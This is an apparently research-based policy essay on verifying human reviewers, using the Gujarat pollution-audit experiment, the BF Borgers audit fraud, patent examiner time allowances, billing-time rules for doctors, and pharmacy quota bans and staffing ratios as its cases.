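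Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported the readings to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The scheme already capped each audit team at 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

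The safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The cap left them time to do the work, but a plant could still hire someone who would report the numbers it wanted. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

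All 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, took part in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
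- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

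A single mismatch proves little, because a plant's pollution varies from day to day. The researchers therefore averaged the differences across nine pollutants. Readings that were too high could offset ones that were too low, so the formula rewarded auditors more for unbiased readings than for precise ones.

At the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Those plants' auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and 73 per cent of their readings fell just below it. The visits found 59 per cent of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limits.

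Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at plants in the new one, so the difference was not due to more honest auditors joining the reform. But false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system reported 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

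About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, a borderline statistically significant result, and air pollution showed no clear change. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' network, J-PAL, says that plants cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28 per cent, which obscures the difference between the air and water results.

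The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and her colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so only those plants risked much from an honest report.

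### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test them separately. The researchers also argued that some parts would do little alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would attract business, which would work against the backchecks. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing them.

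The bonus for accuracy began a year later. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had drifted down during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no such jump at the other plants. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it, and something else could have changed at the same time.

Backchecks alone also seem to improve reporting. Near the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently been backchecked at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at their other old-system plants, probably because they realised they might be checked there too. At the reformed plants, where auditors already expected checks, a recent backcheck made no difference.

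The researchers tentatively estimated a cost of $1,300 per plant and benefits worth $7,300. They cautioned that the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does, and that they had counted only part of what plants spent on cleaning up. The experiment lasted two years, and over a longer period the plants or auditors might have found ways to influence the people doing the backchecks.

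Gujarat adopted much of the reform statewide in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, plants pay a fixed price, and the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

The national rules that India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025 also require random assignment. They leave fees to later guidelines. They require an agency to monitor auditors' performance, but the provisions on assignment, fees and monitoring do not require anyone to recheck a random share of audits. Elsewhere the rules still mention auditors working "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit. If the guidelines do not fill these gaps, India will have adopted random assignment, the cheapest part of the reform to run, without the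 rechecks that show whether auditors report truthfully.

### Inspections of company auditors

American companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, much as Gujarat's plants once chose their auditors. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise these accountants, with the power to investigate and fine them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it.

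The PCAOB reviews a selection of each firm's audits and reports how many had serious deficiencies. In 2025 it reviewed 29 audits by BDO, a large accounting firm, and found serious deficiencies in 10 (PCAOB, 2026). One company corrected its published accounts in connection with the inspection, which is good evidence that inspectors can find errors that matter to investors.

The figures are much less useful as a measure of quality. Even if inspectors had chosen the 29 audits at random, the true share of deficient audits at BDO could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. If they looked for risky audits instead, the true share is probably lower than the one they found. PCAOB (2026) warns, in a report on another firm, that its results are "not necessarily comparable over time or among firms". That firm had one company client, and inspectors found serious deficiencies in that client's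 audit in both 2023 and 2025, which gives a rate of 100 per cent.

As with the federal surveys of cytology laboratories, a falling rate may only mean that inspectors looked at a different mix of work.

Random assignment might work less well for auditing large companies than it did in Gujarat, because a new auditor every year would have to learn the company's books from scratch. Duflo and her colleagues suggested assigning auditors for several years at a time.

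### The BF Borgers case

BF Borgers, a Colorado accounting firm, had a volume of work that ought to attract inspectors. According to the NZ Herald, it had the eighth-largest client list of any American audit firm, with about 50 staff, ten of them certified public accountants. Its owner, Benjamin Borgers, signed more than 140 audit opinions in one year, far more than any other accountant in the country. If he worked 2,000 hours that year and did nothing else, he had about 14 hours for each opinion.

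On 3 May 2024 the SEC (2024) announced that it had charged Borgers and the firm with fraud. It found that staff had copied the papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 clients made filings that relied on the firm's work, and at least 75 per cent of those filings contained audits or reviews that did not meet professional standards.

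Each audit needed a second reviewer's approval before the firm could issue a report. The audit papers falsely stated that both Borgers and this reviewer had checked the work. Debevoise (2024), a law firm, reports that one employee entered the electronic approvals of the partner, the second reviewer and the staff auditor within seconds of each other. Requiring three approvals therefore did not ensure that three people checked the work. But the software recorded the time of each approval, and these times became part of the evidence against the firm. Clients could not see these records, and the SEC's order mentions no warning signs that they should have noticed.

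Borgers and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted a permanent ban from auditing companies that file with the SEC. The PCAOB later fined a former partner of the firm $15,000 for a deficient audit and for breaking partner rotation rules, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Ex-BF Borgers Partner’s Bad Auditing Judgment Results in $15,000 Fine*.

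Inspectors had already found serious problems at BF Borgers. PCAOB (2023), the report on the 2021 inspection, has about eight pages on audits in which the firm had not properly supported its opinions. The NZ Herald also reports that every audit the PCAOB inspected was deficient. Faults this common are easy to detect with a small sample. If three quarters of a firm's audits are faulty, a random sample of two will include at least one faulty audit 94 per cent of the time.

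Acting on the findings took much longer. The PCAOB published its report in 2023, and the firm kept its clients until the SEC banned it the following year. Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* criticises the PCAOB for long delays in publishing inspection reports and disciplinary orders. An investor who reads a report two years after the inspection has probably relied on more of the firm's audits in the meantime.

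Inspectors also could not review every audit. They had not yet reviewed the firm's audits of Trump Media, its largest client by market value, according to The Star's *Trump Media’s accounting firm accused of fraud* (2024). More than 80 per cent of the firm's clients were too small to trade on a major exchange. The loss of one of these companies would attract little attention, but together they gave the firm a large business.

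### Random and targeted audits compared

High volume is a useful warning sign in accounting. Bloomberg Law describes a partner at the accounting firm Marcum with 75 listed clients and a second reviewer there with 118. At Withum, another firm, a partner worked about 100 hours a week for two weeks in a row. An inspector with limited time would do well to start with people like these.

Suppose a regulator can reread 1,000 files from 100 signers. Five of the signers approve files without reading them, and 10 per cent of the files they approve are faulty. The other 95 review properly, and 1 per cent of the files they approve are faulty. A warning sign such as high volume picks out 20 signers, including four of the five who don't read the files.

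| | Random: 10 files from every signer | Targeted: 50 files from each of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty files found, on average | 14.5 | 28 |
| Fault rate in the sample | 1.45% | 2.8% |
| True fault rate, if all sign equally many files | 1.45% | 1.45% |
| Careless signers checked | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Faults per careless signer checked | 1 | 5 |

The targeted audit finds nearly twice as many faults and easily identifies four careless signers, because each of them has about five faults while a typical careful signer has one or none. With ten files per signer, the random audit would find a fault for about three of the careless signers and about nine of the careful ones, so its results would not distinguish the two groups. The random audit estimates the overall fault rate correctly, whereas the targeted audit makes it look almost twice as high as it is.

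A targeted audit will keep missing careless signers who don't show its warning sign, as long as that sign stays the same. If the others learn that the regulator looks only at people with more than 100 clients, they can stay at 100 or fewer and keep signing files they haven't read. A random audit has no threshold to avoid. If each visit by a Gujarat auditor had an independent one in five chance of a backcheck, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have an 89 per cent chance of facing at least one.

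Spreading checks widely can also be wasteful. The same researchers studied government inspections of plants in Gujarat. According to a summary in Grantome, a database of research grants, extra inspections were costly because officials had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. The audit experiment also suggests this, since nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants.

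Gujarat's auditors knew that one reading in five would be rechecked, but not which one. Most regulators would probably do best to combine random rechecks like these, in numbers large enough to estimate the fault rate and reach signers who show no warning signs, with closer, targeted checks of suspicious signers. They should report the two results separately, because a combined rate would rise whenever the targeting improved, even if the signers were no worse.

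## Time per decision as a test of review, 2014 to 2026

Measuring a reviewer's time is much easier than having a second person recheck signed files, because software records when someone opened and signed a file, and bills show how many services a doctor provided on a given day. Regulators who rely on such records assume that people decide better when they have more time, which research on American patent examiners supports. They also assume that the recorded time was spent on the review, which is much harder to establish.

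### Patent examiners after a promotion

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office search earlier patents and publications to check that an invention is new and would not have been obvious to people in its field. They spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including letters and interviews.

Granting a patent is easier than refusing one because the law presumes that an application meets the requirements, and an examiner who cannot state a reason for refusal must grant it. Refusing an invention as obvious takes especially long. The examiner usually has to find several earlier documents that each cover part of the invention, then judge whether combining them would have been obvious. If she runs out of time before finding them, she has no grounds to refuse.

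The US Patent and Trademark Office sets the hours for each application by field and by the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale, and each promotion cuts them by 10 to 15 per cent. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these cuts to study what happens when a reviewer has less time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through their careers, using 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group that handles one technology, so a promoted examiner should not receive better inventions than before. Comparing each examiner with her own earlier record also keeps differences in strictness between examiners from distorting the result.

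The table shows the hours allowed in two fields and the rise in the grant rate across all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with grade 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +2.8 points |
| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +6.4 |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +10.2 |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +13.5 |
| 13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.1 |
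| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +19.0 |

Across all grades, examiners granted 68 per cent of applications. When Frakes and Wasserman controlled for years of experience, the rise in the grant rate from grade 7 to grade 14 shrank to 10.8 percentage points, still a large increase. Promoted examiners contributed a smaller share of the earlier documents cited in each patent, a rough sign that they searched less. Obviousness also made up a smaller share of their grounds for refusal.

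The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Owners must pay to keep a patent in force, and after eight years they were 42 percentage points less likely to renew one granted by a grade 14 examiner than one granted by a grade 7 examiner. But renewal measures what a patent is worth to its owner, who may drop a valid one because the product failed. Frakes and Wasserman also assumed that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. An examiner with twice as much time might instead find more reasons to refuse good inventions.

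Promotion changes supervision as well as time. A senior colleague must approve a junior examiner's decisions, while an examiner at grade 14 can sign everything alone, so examiners might grant more because nobody checks them. However, the grant rate also rose at the earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same. It jumped at each promotion and eventually slowly fell, by about 7 points among examiners who stayed at grade 14 for nine years or more. Supervisors would have had to relax suddenly and then slowly become stricter to produce that pattern. More likely, examiners gradually got used to a shorter allowance.

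Haste can also lead to refusals. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes another study in which Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners often issued rushed, poor refusals near their deadlines. Applicants can reply to a first refusal, so a hurried examiner can probably send a weak one and deal with the application later.

### Drug patents and the cost of more time

A later study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), used a better test of whether a patent was valid. It treated a European refusal as a sign that the American examiner had made a mistake in granting the patent. This comparison was possible because companies that patent drugs in the United States usually apply in Europe too, where the patent office has similar legal standards and spends more on each application.

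They distinguished patents on a drug's active ingredient from secondary patents, which cover features such as the way a patient takes it. Secondary patents usually expire later and can keep cheaper copies off the market for longer. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly easily, but judging whether a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious takes a wider search. A shortage of time should therefore matter more for secondary patents.

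In the year after an examiner's promotion, the share of their secondary patents that Europe also allowed was 9.7 percentage points lower than in the year before, against an average of 86 per cent. For active-ingredient patents, the share fell by 2.3 points, which could be chance because the comparison included only 162 patents.

The share of secondary patents that Europe also allowed recovered within about a year of the promotion. Examiners may have learned to work within the shorter allowance, or they may have relaxed for a while after winning the promotion. In February 2010 the office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application, and the share of new secondary patents that Europe also allowed then rose. Relaxation after a promotion cannot explain that rise, because the extra time did not depend on being promoted.

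Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving examiners 50 per cent more time for secondary drug patents would cost about $20 million a year and save $32.2 million in later lawsuits. The savings could plausibly be anywhere from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so they might not cover the cost. Cheaper drugs would be a much larger benefit, worth about $3.9 billion to buyers in present value. But lower profits might discourage companies from developing new drugs, and researchers disagree about how strong that effect is.

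The law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that examining every application carefully is wasteful, because owners license or litigate only a minority of patents and courts can examine those. In a later article, Frakes and Wasserman replied that doubling examination time for all patents would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million. Jotwell's reviewer found this a persuasive case for giving examiners somewhat more time, but asked whether the office could hire enough examiners of similar quality and whether the effects of promotion would apply to everyone. Lemley's argument is strongest where someone will later look closely at the cases that matter. It is much weaker for a Pap smear that a screener has called negative, since usually nobody looks at it again.

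These studies measured the hours the office allowed, not the hours examiners spent. They are good evidence that a realistic allowance improves decisions on average, but they do not help a supervisor tell whether an examiner read a particular application.

### Turning bills into time records

Some health systems estimate doctors' working time from their bills, while Australia counts services. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Prescribed pattern of services* (2026), a doctor who provides 80 or more attendances, mainly consultations, on each of 20 or more days in a year has engaged in "inappropriate practice" unless the circumstances were exceptional. The count covers all the doctor's workplaces. A second threshold, 30 telephone services on each of 20 days, took effect on 1 October 2022, according to the department's *Commencement of New Prescribed Pattern of Services*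 (2025).

Eighty attendances in an eight-hour day leave six minutes for each. The same threshold applies to a doctor who works 12 hours and has nine minutes for each. The department's *Prescribed pattern of services (the 80/20 and 30/20 rules)* (2026) confirms that doctors may exceed 80 in a day if every service is necessary and appropriate. They can do so on up to 19 days a year, or provide 79 services every day, without reaching the threshold. A shortage of other doctors nearby can count as an exceptional circumstance, which protects some patients in remote places.

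The department monitors claims and must refer anyone who passes either threshold to Professional Services Review, an independent agency. Professional Services Review's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) counts 39 such referrals that year, ten for attendances and 29 for telephone services. In a few cases the documents indicated that the doctor had not passed the threshold. The agency accepted hardly any claims of exceptional circumstances but often found mitigating factors that affected the outcome.

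In 2025–26 the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing sent 124 referrals, 28 of them under these rules, according to its *Practitioner Review Program* (2026). Three of the 28 were for attendances and 25 were for telephone services. Thirty telephone calls in eight hours leave 16 minutes for each, which is ample for many calls, so most of the volume cases have little to do with impossible speed.

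The fall from ten attendance cases to three may be partly due to warnings. *The Department of Health and Aged Care is increasing Medicare compliance monitoring*, a notice from the doctors' indemnity provider MIPS, reports that the department planned to write to everyone who had provided at least 70 services on ten or more days in the year to October 2024. A doctor who responds to such a letter by cutting her busiest days from 85 attendances to 75 is safe from referral, but over an eight-hour day each patient gains less than a minute.

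Germany takes account of the type of service. KVBW, the association of health-insurance doctors in the state of Baden-Württemberg, explains that the fee schedule gives many services a standard number of minutes. If a doctor bills *n* services of each type and *m* is the standard time for that type, her implied hours are

Σ (*n* × *m*) / 60

The association looks more closely at anyone whose total exceeds 12 hours on at least three days in a quarter. A commentary for family doctors, *Plausi-Zeiten sind manchmal alles andere als plausibel!* ("Plausibility times are sometimes anything but plausible!"), gives a second limit of 780 hours a quarter, or 60 hours a week for 13 weeks. It objects that most family doctors' services are paid at flat rates. A doctor may then bill the same for a patient who visits once as for one who visits five times, so the hours implied by the billing can differ greatly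 from the hours worked.

A standard time can also include work done without the patient present. If the standard for a 50-minute therapy session is 70 minutes, to allow for preparation and notes, a therapist with 11 sessions in one day has an implied working day of 12 hours and 50 minutes. She would have spent just over nine hours with patients and may have written the notes at the weekend.

German procedure allows for errors in the estimated hours. Under the rules that KVBW (2022) published, a time check alone is not enough to correct a doctor's bills. The association must first conclude that the doctor billed incorrectly. In Australia, exceeding the permitted number of services is itself the offence unless the doctor has an exceptional excuse. The German approach is safer when the hours are estimates, because estimates can be badly wrong, as Matsumoto showed with Fang and Gong's figures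 for American doctors. An Australian official only has to count services, which leaves less room for error, but the count gives little indication of how long each one took.

### Why short times convict and long times do not acquit

A short enough decision time proves that nobody reviewed the file, without further evidence about the doctor's attention or motives. If a refusal depends on a 20-page medical record, a doctor who decided in 1.2 seconds, the average ProPublica reported at Cigna, cannot have read it.

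Time per decision is a fair test only if the log includes reading time. Otherwise, someone who reads 40 files in the morning and signs them all in one minute at noon will appear to have spent 1.5 seconds on each. The minimum time also depends on what the signer is certifying. A clerk may need only five seconds to confirm that two dates match. A doctor who spends one minute on a 20-page record cannot have read all of it, but she may have read the one page that decided the case. A fair minimum would therefore be the time the fastest competent reviewer needs for that kind of file, which is far below the average.

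A plausible time proves much less than an implausibly short one, because a file can stay open while the reviewer answers email. Suppose ten of 100 reviewers do not read their files. Five sign within seconds, and the other five leave each file open for ten minutes, as long as a careful colleague takes. Their times identify only the first five. Five of the remaining 95 reviewers still do not read their files, so a normal time lowers the chance that a reviewer does not read the files only from 10 per cent to about 5.

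If the five fast reviewers learn how the employer caught them and start leaving their files open too, all 100 reviewers will have normal times, and the log will no longer help to find the ten who don't read. Software could also record scrolling or mouse movements, but a reviewer can scroll through a document without reading it.

### Minimum review times

An employer could go further and have the software lock the approval button for the first few minutes. This would stop people from signing in seconds, but they could still wait out the lock without reading the file.

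A lock on signing also limits volume if the reviewer can open only one file at a time. With a three-minute lock, she can sign at most 160 files in an eight-hour day. The eight-hour minimum for reading 100 Pap smear slides similarly limits a day's work. If the reviewer can open ten files at once, all ten locks run at the same time and the limit rises to 1,600.

A uniform minimum time per file can take time away from the files that need it most. Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes a day for 100 files, of which 50 are easy and take one minute each and 50 are hard and take eight. She needs 450 minutes. A three-minute minimum raises the total for the easy files from 50 minutes to 150, so she now needs 550. If her employer doesn't reduce the number of files, she has to cut the hard ones to an average of 6.6 minutes each to finish in 480.

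The lock would also hide evidence, because people who used to sign after five seconds would sign after three minutes, and their times would look like everyone else's. An employer who records times without a lock can start by rechecking the decisions that were signed fastest.

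## Quota bans for pharmacists and supervision ratios for anaesthetists, 2021 to 2026

Even where per-signature payment is banned, employers can rush reviewers by setting targets for how many items they must finish. Pharmacists at American chain stores have complained about such targets for years. Before a patient receives a prescription, a pharmacist must verify it and check that the drug is safe with the patient's other medicines. Since 2021 several states have restricted the targets or required more staff, but they have not capped prescriptions as the government caps Pap smear slides. Other rules limit how many assistants or operations one professional may supervise at once.

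### Prescriptions per hour and errors

Gianutsos (2025), a training course for pharmacists, reports research in which errors rose significantly once a pharmacist filled more than 20 to 24 prescriptions an hour. At 24 an hour, each prescription gets an average of 2.5 minutes. In a 2001 survey of Texas pharmacists, the estimated risk of error also rose with the number filled per hour.

This evidence is too weak to support a precise limit. Two of the three papers that Gianutsos cites for the 20 to 24 range date from the mid-1990s, before pharmacists gave many of the vaccines and tests that now take up their time. Busy pharmacies may also differ from quiet ones in other ways that cause errors. *Pharmacists’ Satisfaction with Work and Working Conditions in New Zealand* cites research that links dispensing errors to missed breaks, interruptions and poor layout as well as workload.

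Errors are common enough to matter at any speed. Gianutsos reports a pooled estimate, from 62 studies, of errors in 1.6 per cent of prescriptions. At that rate, a pharmacist handling 24 prescriptions an hour for ten hours would make nearly four errors a day, most of them minor.

Chicago Tribune investigators tested pharmacies with something close to seeded errors. They presented pairs of prescriptions that were dangerous to take together, and 52 per cent of the pharmacies gave no warning. In response, Chicago's city council considered a limit of ten prescriptions an hour in 2017. Illinois instead passed a law, in force from 2020, that guarantees breaks and limits shifts to 12 hours. More than 30 years ago, the National Pharmacists Association recommended a maximum of 15 prescriptions an hour, but Gianutsos's survey of state rules lists no state with an hourly limit.

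### California's quota ban

California banned quotas in chain pharmacies from 1 January 2022. *SB 362 What is a Quota* (2023), a leaflet from UFCW Local 324, a union that represents pharmacy workers, calls the law the first of its kind in the country. The union campaigned for it with the California Pharmacists Association because chains made union members meet sales benchmarks that could conflict with their professional judgement.

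California's *Business and Professions Code section 4113.7* (2022) defines a quota as a fixed number or formula against which a chain measures how often an individual pharmacist or technician performs licensed work. The definition covers prescriptions filled, services to patients, programmes offered and revenue. A chain may not set such a quota or tell its staff about one, which bars managers from passing on a target by word of mouth. The chain may still measure a whole store's revenue if the figure is not calculated from individuals' work, and may assess staff for competence and quality without using quotas.

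The National Association of Chain Drug Stores and the state's retailers opposed the bill, writing that it would prohibit pharmacies from using metrics to evaluate employees (NACDS, 2021). This overstates the law, which allows a chain to judge a pharmacist by her error rate. But an employer that cannot count prescriptions loses an easy way to notice a pharmacist who does very little.

The quota ban removes pressure from a pharmacist without reducing her work. If 300 customers bring in prescriptions while she is the only pharmacist on duty, she still has 300 to check. The ban also permits revenue targets for the whole store, which may feel much like personal targets when she works there alone. Under the California Legislature's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 4317* (2021), a chain avoids punishment if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that the quota was contrary to its policy, so a company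 with a good written policy has a defence when a district manager sets targets anyway.

### Staffing rules in California, Virginia and Nevada

California's next law dealt with the workload itself. The law firm Hinshaw's guide, *California Expands "No Pharmacist Left Alone" Pharmacy Staffing Requirements* (2023), describes the survey that led to the law. In chain stores, 91 per cent of pharmacists thought their staffing was too low for adequate patient care, compared with 37 per cent in independent pharmacies. Ninety per cent of chain-store pharmacists also said their pharmacy had a queue that tracked how long prescriptions had been waiting.

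Since January 2024, the pharmacist in charge of a California pharmacy has had the authority to decide its staffing. A chain pharmacy must also have at least one clerk or technician working only on pharmacy tasks during business hours, unless the pharmacist on duty waives this. Pharmacies with fewer than 75 prescriptions a day are generally exempt. The law also made it unprofessional conduct to promise prescriptions within a set time, unless a law or contract requires it. The quota ban may miss this kind of pressure, since a promise to fill prescriptions within 15 minutes doesn't set a number that anyone must fill.

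Virginia's restriction on quotas is looser than California's. The Virginia Board of Pharmacy's *Regulations Governing the Practice of Pharmacy* (2025), in force since 27 August 2025, restrict pharmacy owners' use of quotas only "to the extent that they interfere" with appropriate services. An inspector in Virginia therefore has to show that a quota interfered with those services, while an inspector in California only has to show that the quota exists.

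Virginia also requires owners to give pharmacists "adequate time" to verify prescriptions, review the safety of medicines, counsel patients and perform other duties, and forbids them to base staffing on prescription volume alone. A pharmacist who thinks staffing is unsafe can complain on a standard form. The owner must reply and record what it did or why it did nothing, and may not punish the pharmacist for a complaint made in good faith. The pharmacy keeps a copy of the form for three years, so an inspector investigating an error can see whether anyone had warned the owner.

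The Nevada State Board of Pharmacy's *Notice of Intent to Act Upon a Regulation* (2026), which announced a hearing for 4 June, proposes minimum staffing levels based on prescription volume. A pharmacy that expects to fill more than 250 prescriptions in a day would need at least two pharmacists for 75 per cent of its opening hours between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. One that expects to fill more than 500 would need a third, mainly for vaccinations and other services. Rural pharmacies would be exempt from these minimums.

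The table shows the fewest pharmacist-hours the proposal would allow at a pharmacy open for exactly those 12 hours. It leaves out the third pharmacist.

| Prescriptions in the day | Pharmacist-hours required | Prescriptions per pharmacist-hour | Average minutes for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12 | 20.8 | 2.9 |
| 251 | 21 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 21 | 23.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 47.6 | 1.3 |

For up to 500 prescriptions, the proposal would keep this pharmacy just within the range where Gianutsos reports that errors start to rise. Above 500, it would not stop the hourly rate from climbing. Even if the third pharmacist spent all her required hours on dispensing, 1,000 prescriptions would mean 33 per pharmacist per hour. A pharmacy open for only eight hours could give one pharmacist 250 prescriptions, or 31 an hour.

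Each pharmacy would forecast its own volume from past sales and trends, so one that usually fills about 260 prescriptions would have a reason to predict 249. The board expects "little or no economic impact", but that is probably too optimistic if many stores would have to hire a second pharmacist.

Nevada would also require pharmacies to fill most prescriptions within three business days. This would protect patients from the longer waits that workload limits usually cause, but a pharmacy with a backlog would have to hire more staff or work faster. Pharmacists could refuse to give vaccinations when they judged it unsafe, and the pharmacy could not overrule them. Virginia already gives pharmacists this power when only one is on duty.

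None of these rules helps if the pharmacist cannot act on her own judgement. The California State Board of Pharmacy (2024) reported that some pharmacists would have dispensed a medicine if their company's software had not prevented them. The board wanted its regulations to state that AI may assist a pharmacist's clinical judgement but not replace it.

### Enforcement and results

None of these sources compares errors before and after a quota ban or staffing rule. Gianutsos concludes that it "remains to be seen" whether the rules will reduce errors, and describes their enforcement as patchy. Some California pharmacies have failed to give state inspectors the records needed to check a complaint.

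The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Citation Presentation* (2026) suggests that pharmacy offences have become harder to prove. The board closed 2,205 investigations in the year to June 2022 and 2,177 in the eleven months to May 2026. Between those two periods, investigations that ended for lack of evidence rose from 626 to 1,292, and citations fell from 1,274 to 460. These figures cover every kind of pharmacy offence, so they are weak evidence about quotas in particular.

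The board can fine a chain up to $150,000 for a violation that results from a written policy or that a manager expressly encouraged. Its latest figures list three such violations, with average fines between $5,000 and $10,000. The lists of fines against chains do not mention the quota ban, but the ban has its own enforcement section, so cases might not appear in those lists. Chains may also have stopped using quotas, or investigators may be unable to prove that they use them.

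The 2023 law requires California's community pharmacies to report medication errors to an outside body within 14 days. The reports should be useful, but there is no equivalent count from before the law, and a pharmacy that starts reporting more honestly will appear to make more errors. Surveys of pharmacists cannot show whether errors have fallen either. *An analysis of pharmacists' workplace patient safety perceptions* found that chain pharmacists in Tennessee rated safety lower than colleagues elsewhere, and called for research on whether such ratings match measured errors. Repeating the Tribune's test every year in states with and without the new laws would be a better measure, because it does not depend on what pharmacies choose to report.

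### How many technicians one pharmacist may supervise

Technicians count and package medicines, and the supervising pharmacist is responsible for their work. California used to allow one technician for the first pharmacist on duty and two for each additional one. A 2025 law raised this to three for every pharmacist, so the maximum for a pharmacy with three pharmacists on duty rose from five technicians to nine.

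The chains argued that the old ratio overburdened pharmacists and made patients wait. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1503* (2025) quotes the retailers' claim that pharmacists could leave routine tasks to technicians and spend more time advising patients. The retailers also pointed out that California's technicians must complete at least 240 hours of instruction and pass a national exam.

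Many pharmacists agreed that the old ratio was too strict but wanted a smaller change. The California State Board of Pharmacy surveyed about 4,500 pharmacists in March 2024. According to its *Licensing Committee Report* (2024), 82.6 per cent of pharmacists in charge outside institutions such as hospitals rejected the limit of one technician per pharmacist. Of these, 41.8 per cent preferred two technicians, 26.1 per cent three and 9.2 per cent four, while 20.1 per cent wanted the pharmacist in charge to decide.

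The board opposed a 2024 bill that would have allowed four technicians per pharmacist. It supported the 2025 bill, as did the California Pharmacists Association, which praised the bill as a whole for modernising pharmacy rules. The committee had received no opposition by September 2025. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1503*, a late amendment cut the proposed ratio from four technicians to three. It also deleted a requirement for chains to schedule pharmacists with overlapping shifts when they offered services beyond dispensing and vaccination, so chains could use more technicians per pharmacist without having to provide more pharmacists.

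Whether extra technicians improve review depends on how the employer uses them. Suppose a pharmacy fills 20 prescriptions an hour, and each takes four minutes to prepare before the pharmacist checks it. With one technician, the pharmacist spends 20 minutes of every hour on preparation and has two minutes to check each prescription. With a second technician, she does no preparation and has three minutes. If the employer adds a third and accepts as many prescriptions as the technicians can prepare, she has to check 45 an hour, or one every 80 seconds.

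The law gives the pharmacist some protection against this. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, she may refuse to supervise a second technician if she judges that doing so would interfere with her work, and her employer may not punish her for refusing in good faith. She must explain the refusal in writing to the pharmacist in charge no later than 24 hours after the pharmacy posts the schedule. The protection depends on her willingness to tell her employer that she cannot cope.

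### Medicare's limit of four operations

Medicare pays an anaesthetist for directing at most four operations at once and requires her to document specific steps in each patient's care. Another qualified person stays with each patient while she moves between rooms. Unlike a daily cap, this limit lets her direct many short operations or a few long ones.

The main danger when an anaesthetist supervises several operations is that two patients will need her at once. Suppose each operation requires her presence 15 per cent of the time, at moments unrelated to the others. With two operations, both need her at once about 2 per cent of the time. With four, at least two do about 11 per cent of the time. A hospital can reduce the overlap by staggering start times, but it cannot schedule emergencies. A limit on simultaneous operations adjusts for the length of cases but not their difficulty, so it treats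 four healthy patients like four very sick ones.

### Rules that adapt and rules that are easy to check

A legislature might prefer these rules to a cap because the same number of items can take very different amounts of work. Twenty repeat prescriptions for regular customers may take a pharmacist less time than ten new ones for patients who each take eight other medicines, but an hourly cap would count the twenty as twice as much work. An "adequate time" standard can cover both cases, and the pharmacist on duty can judge it better than an official setting one number for the whole state.

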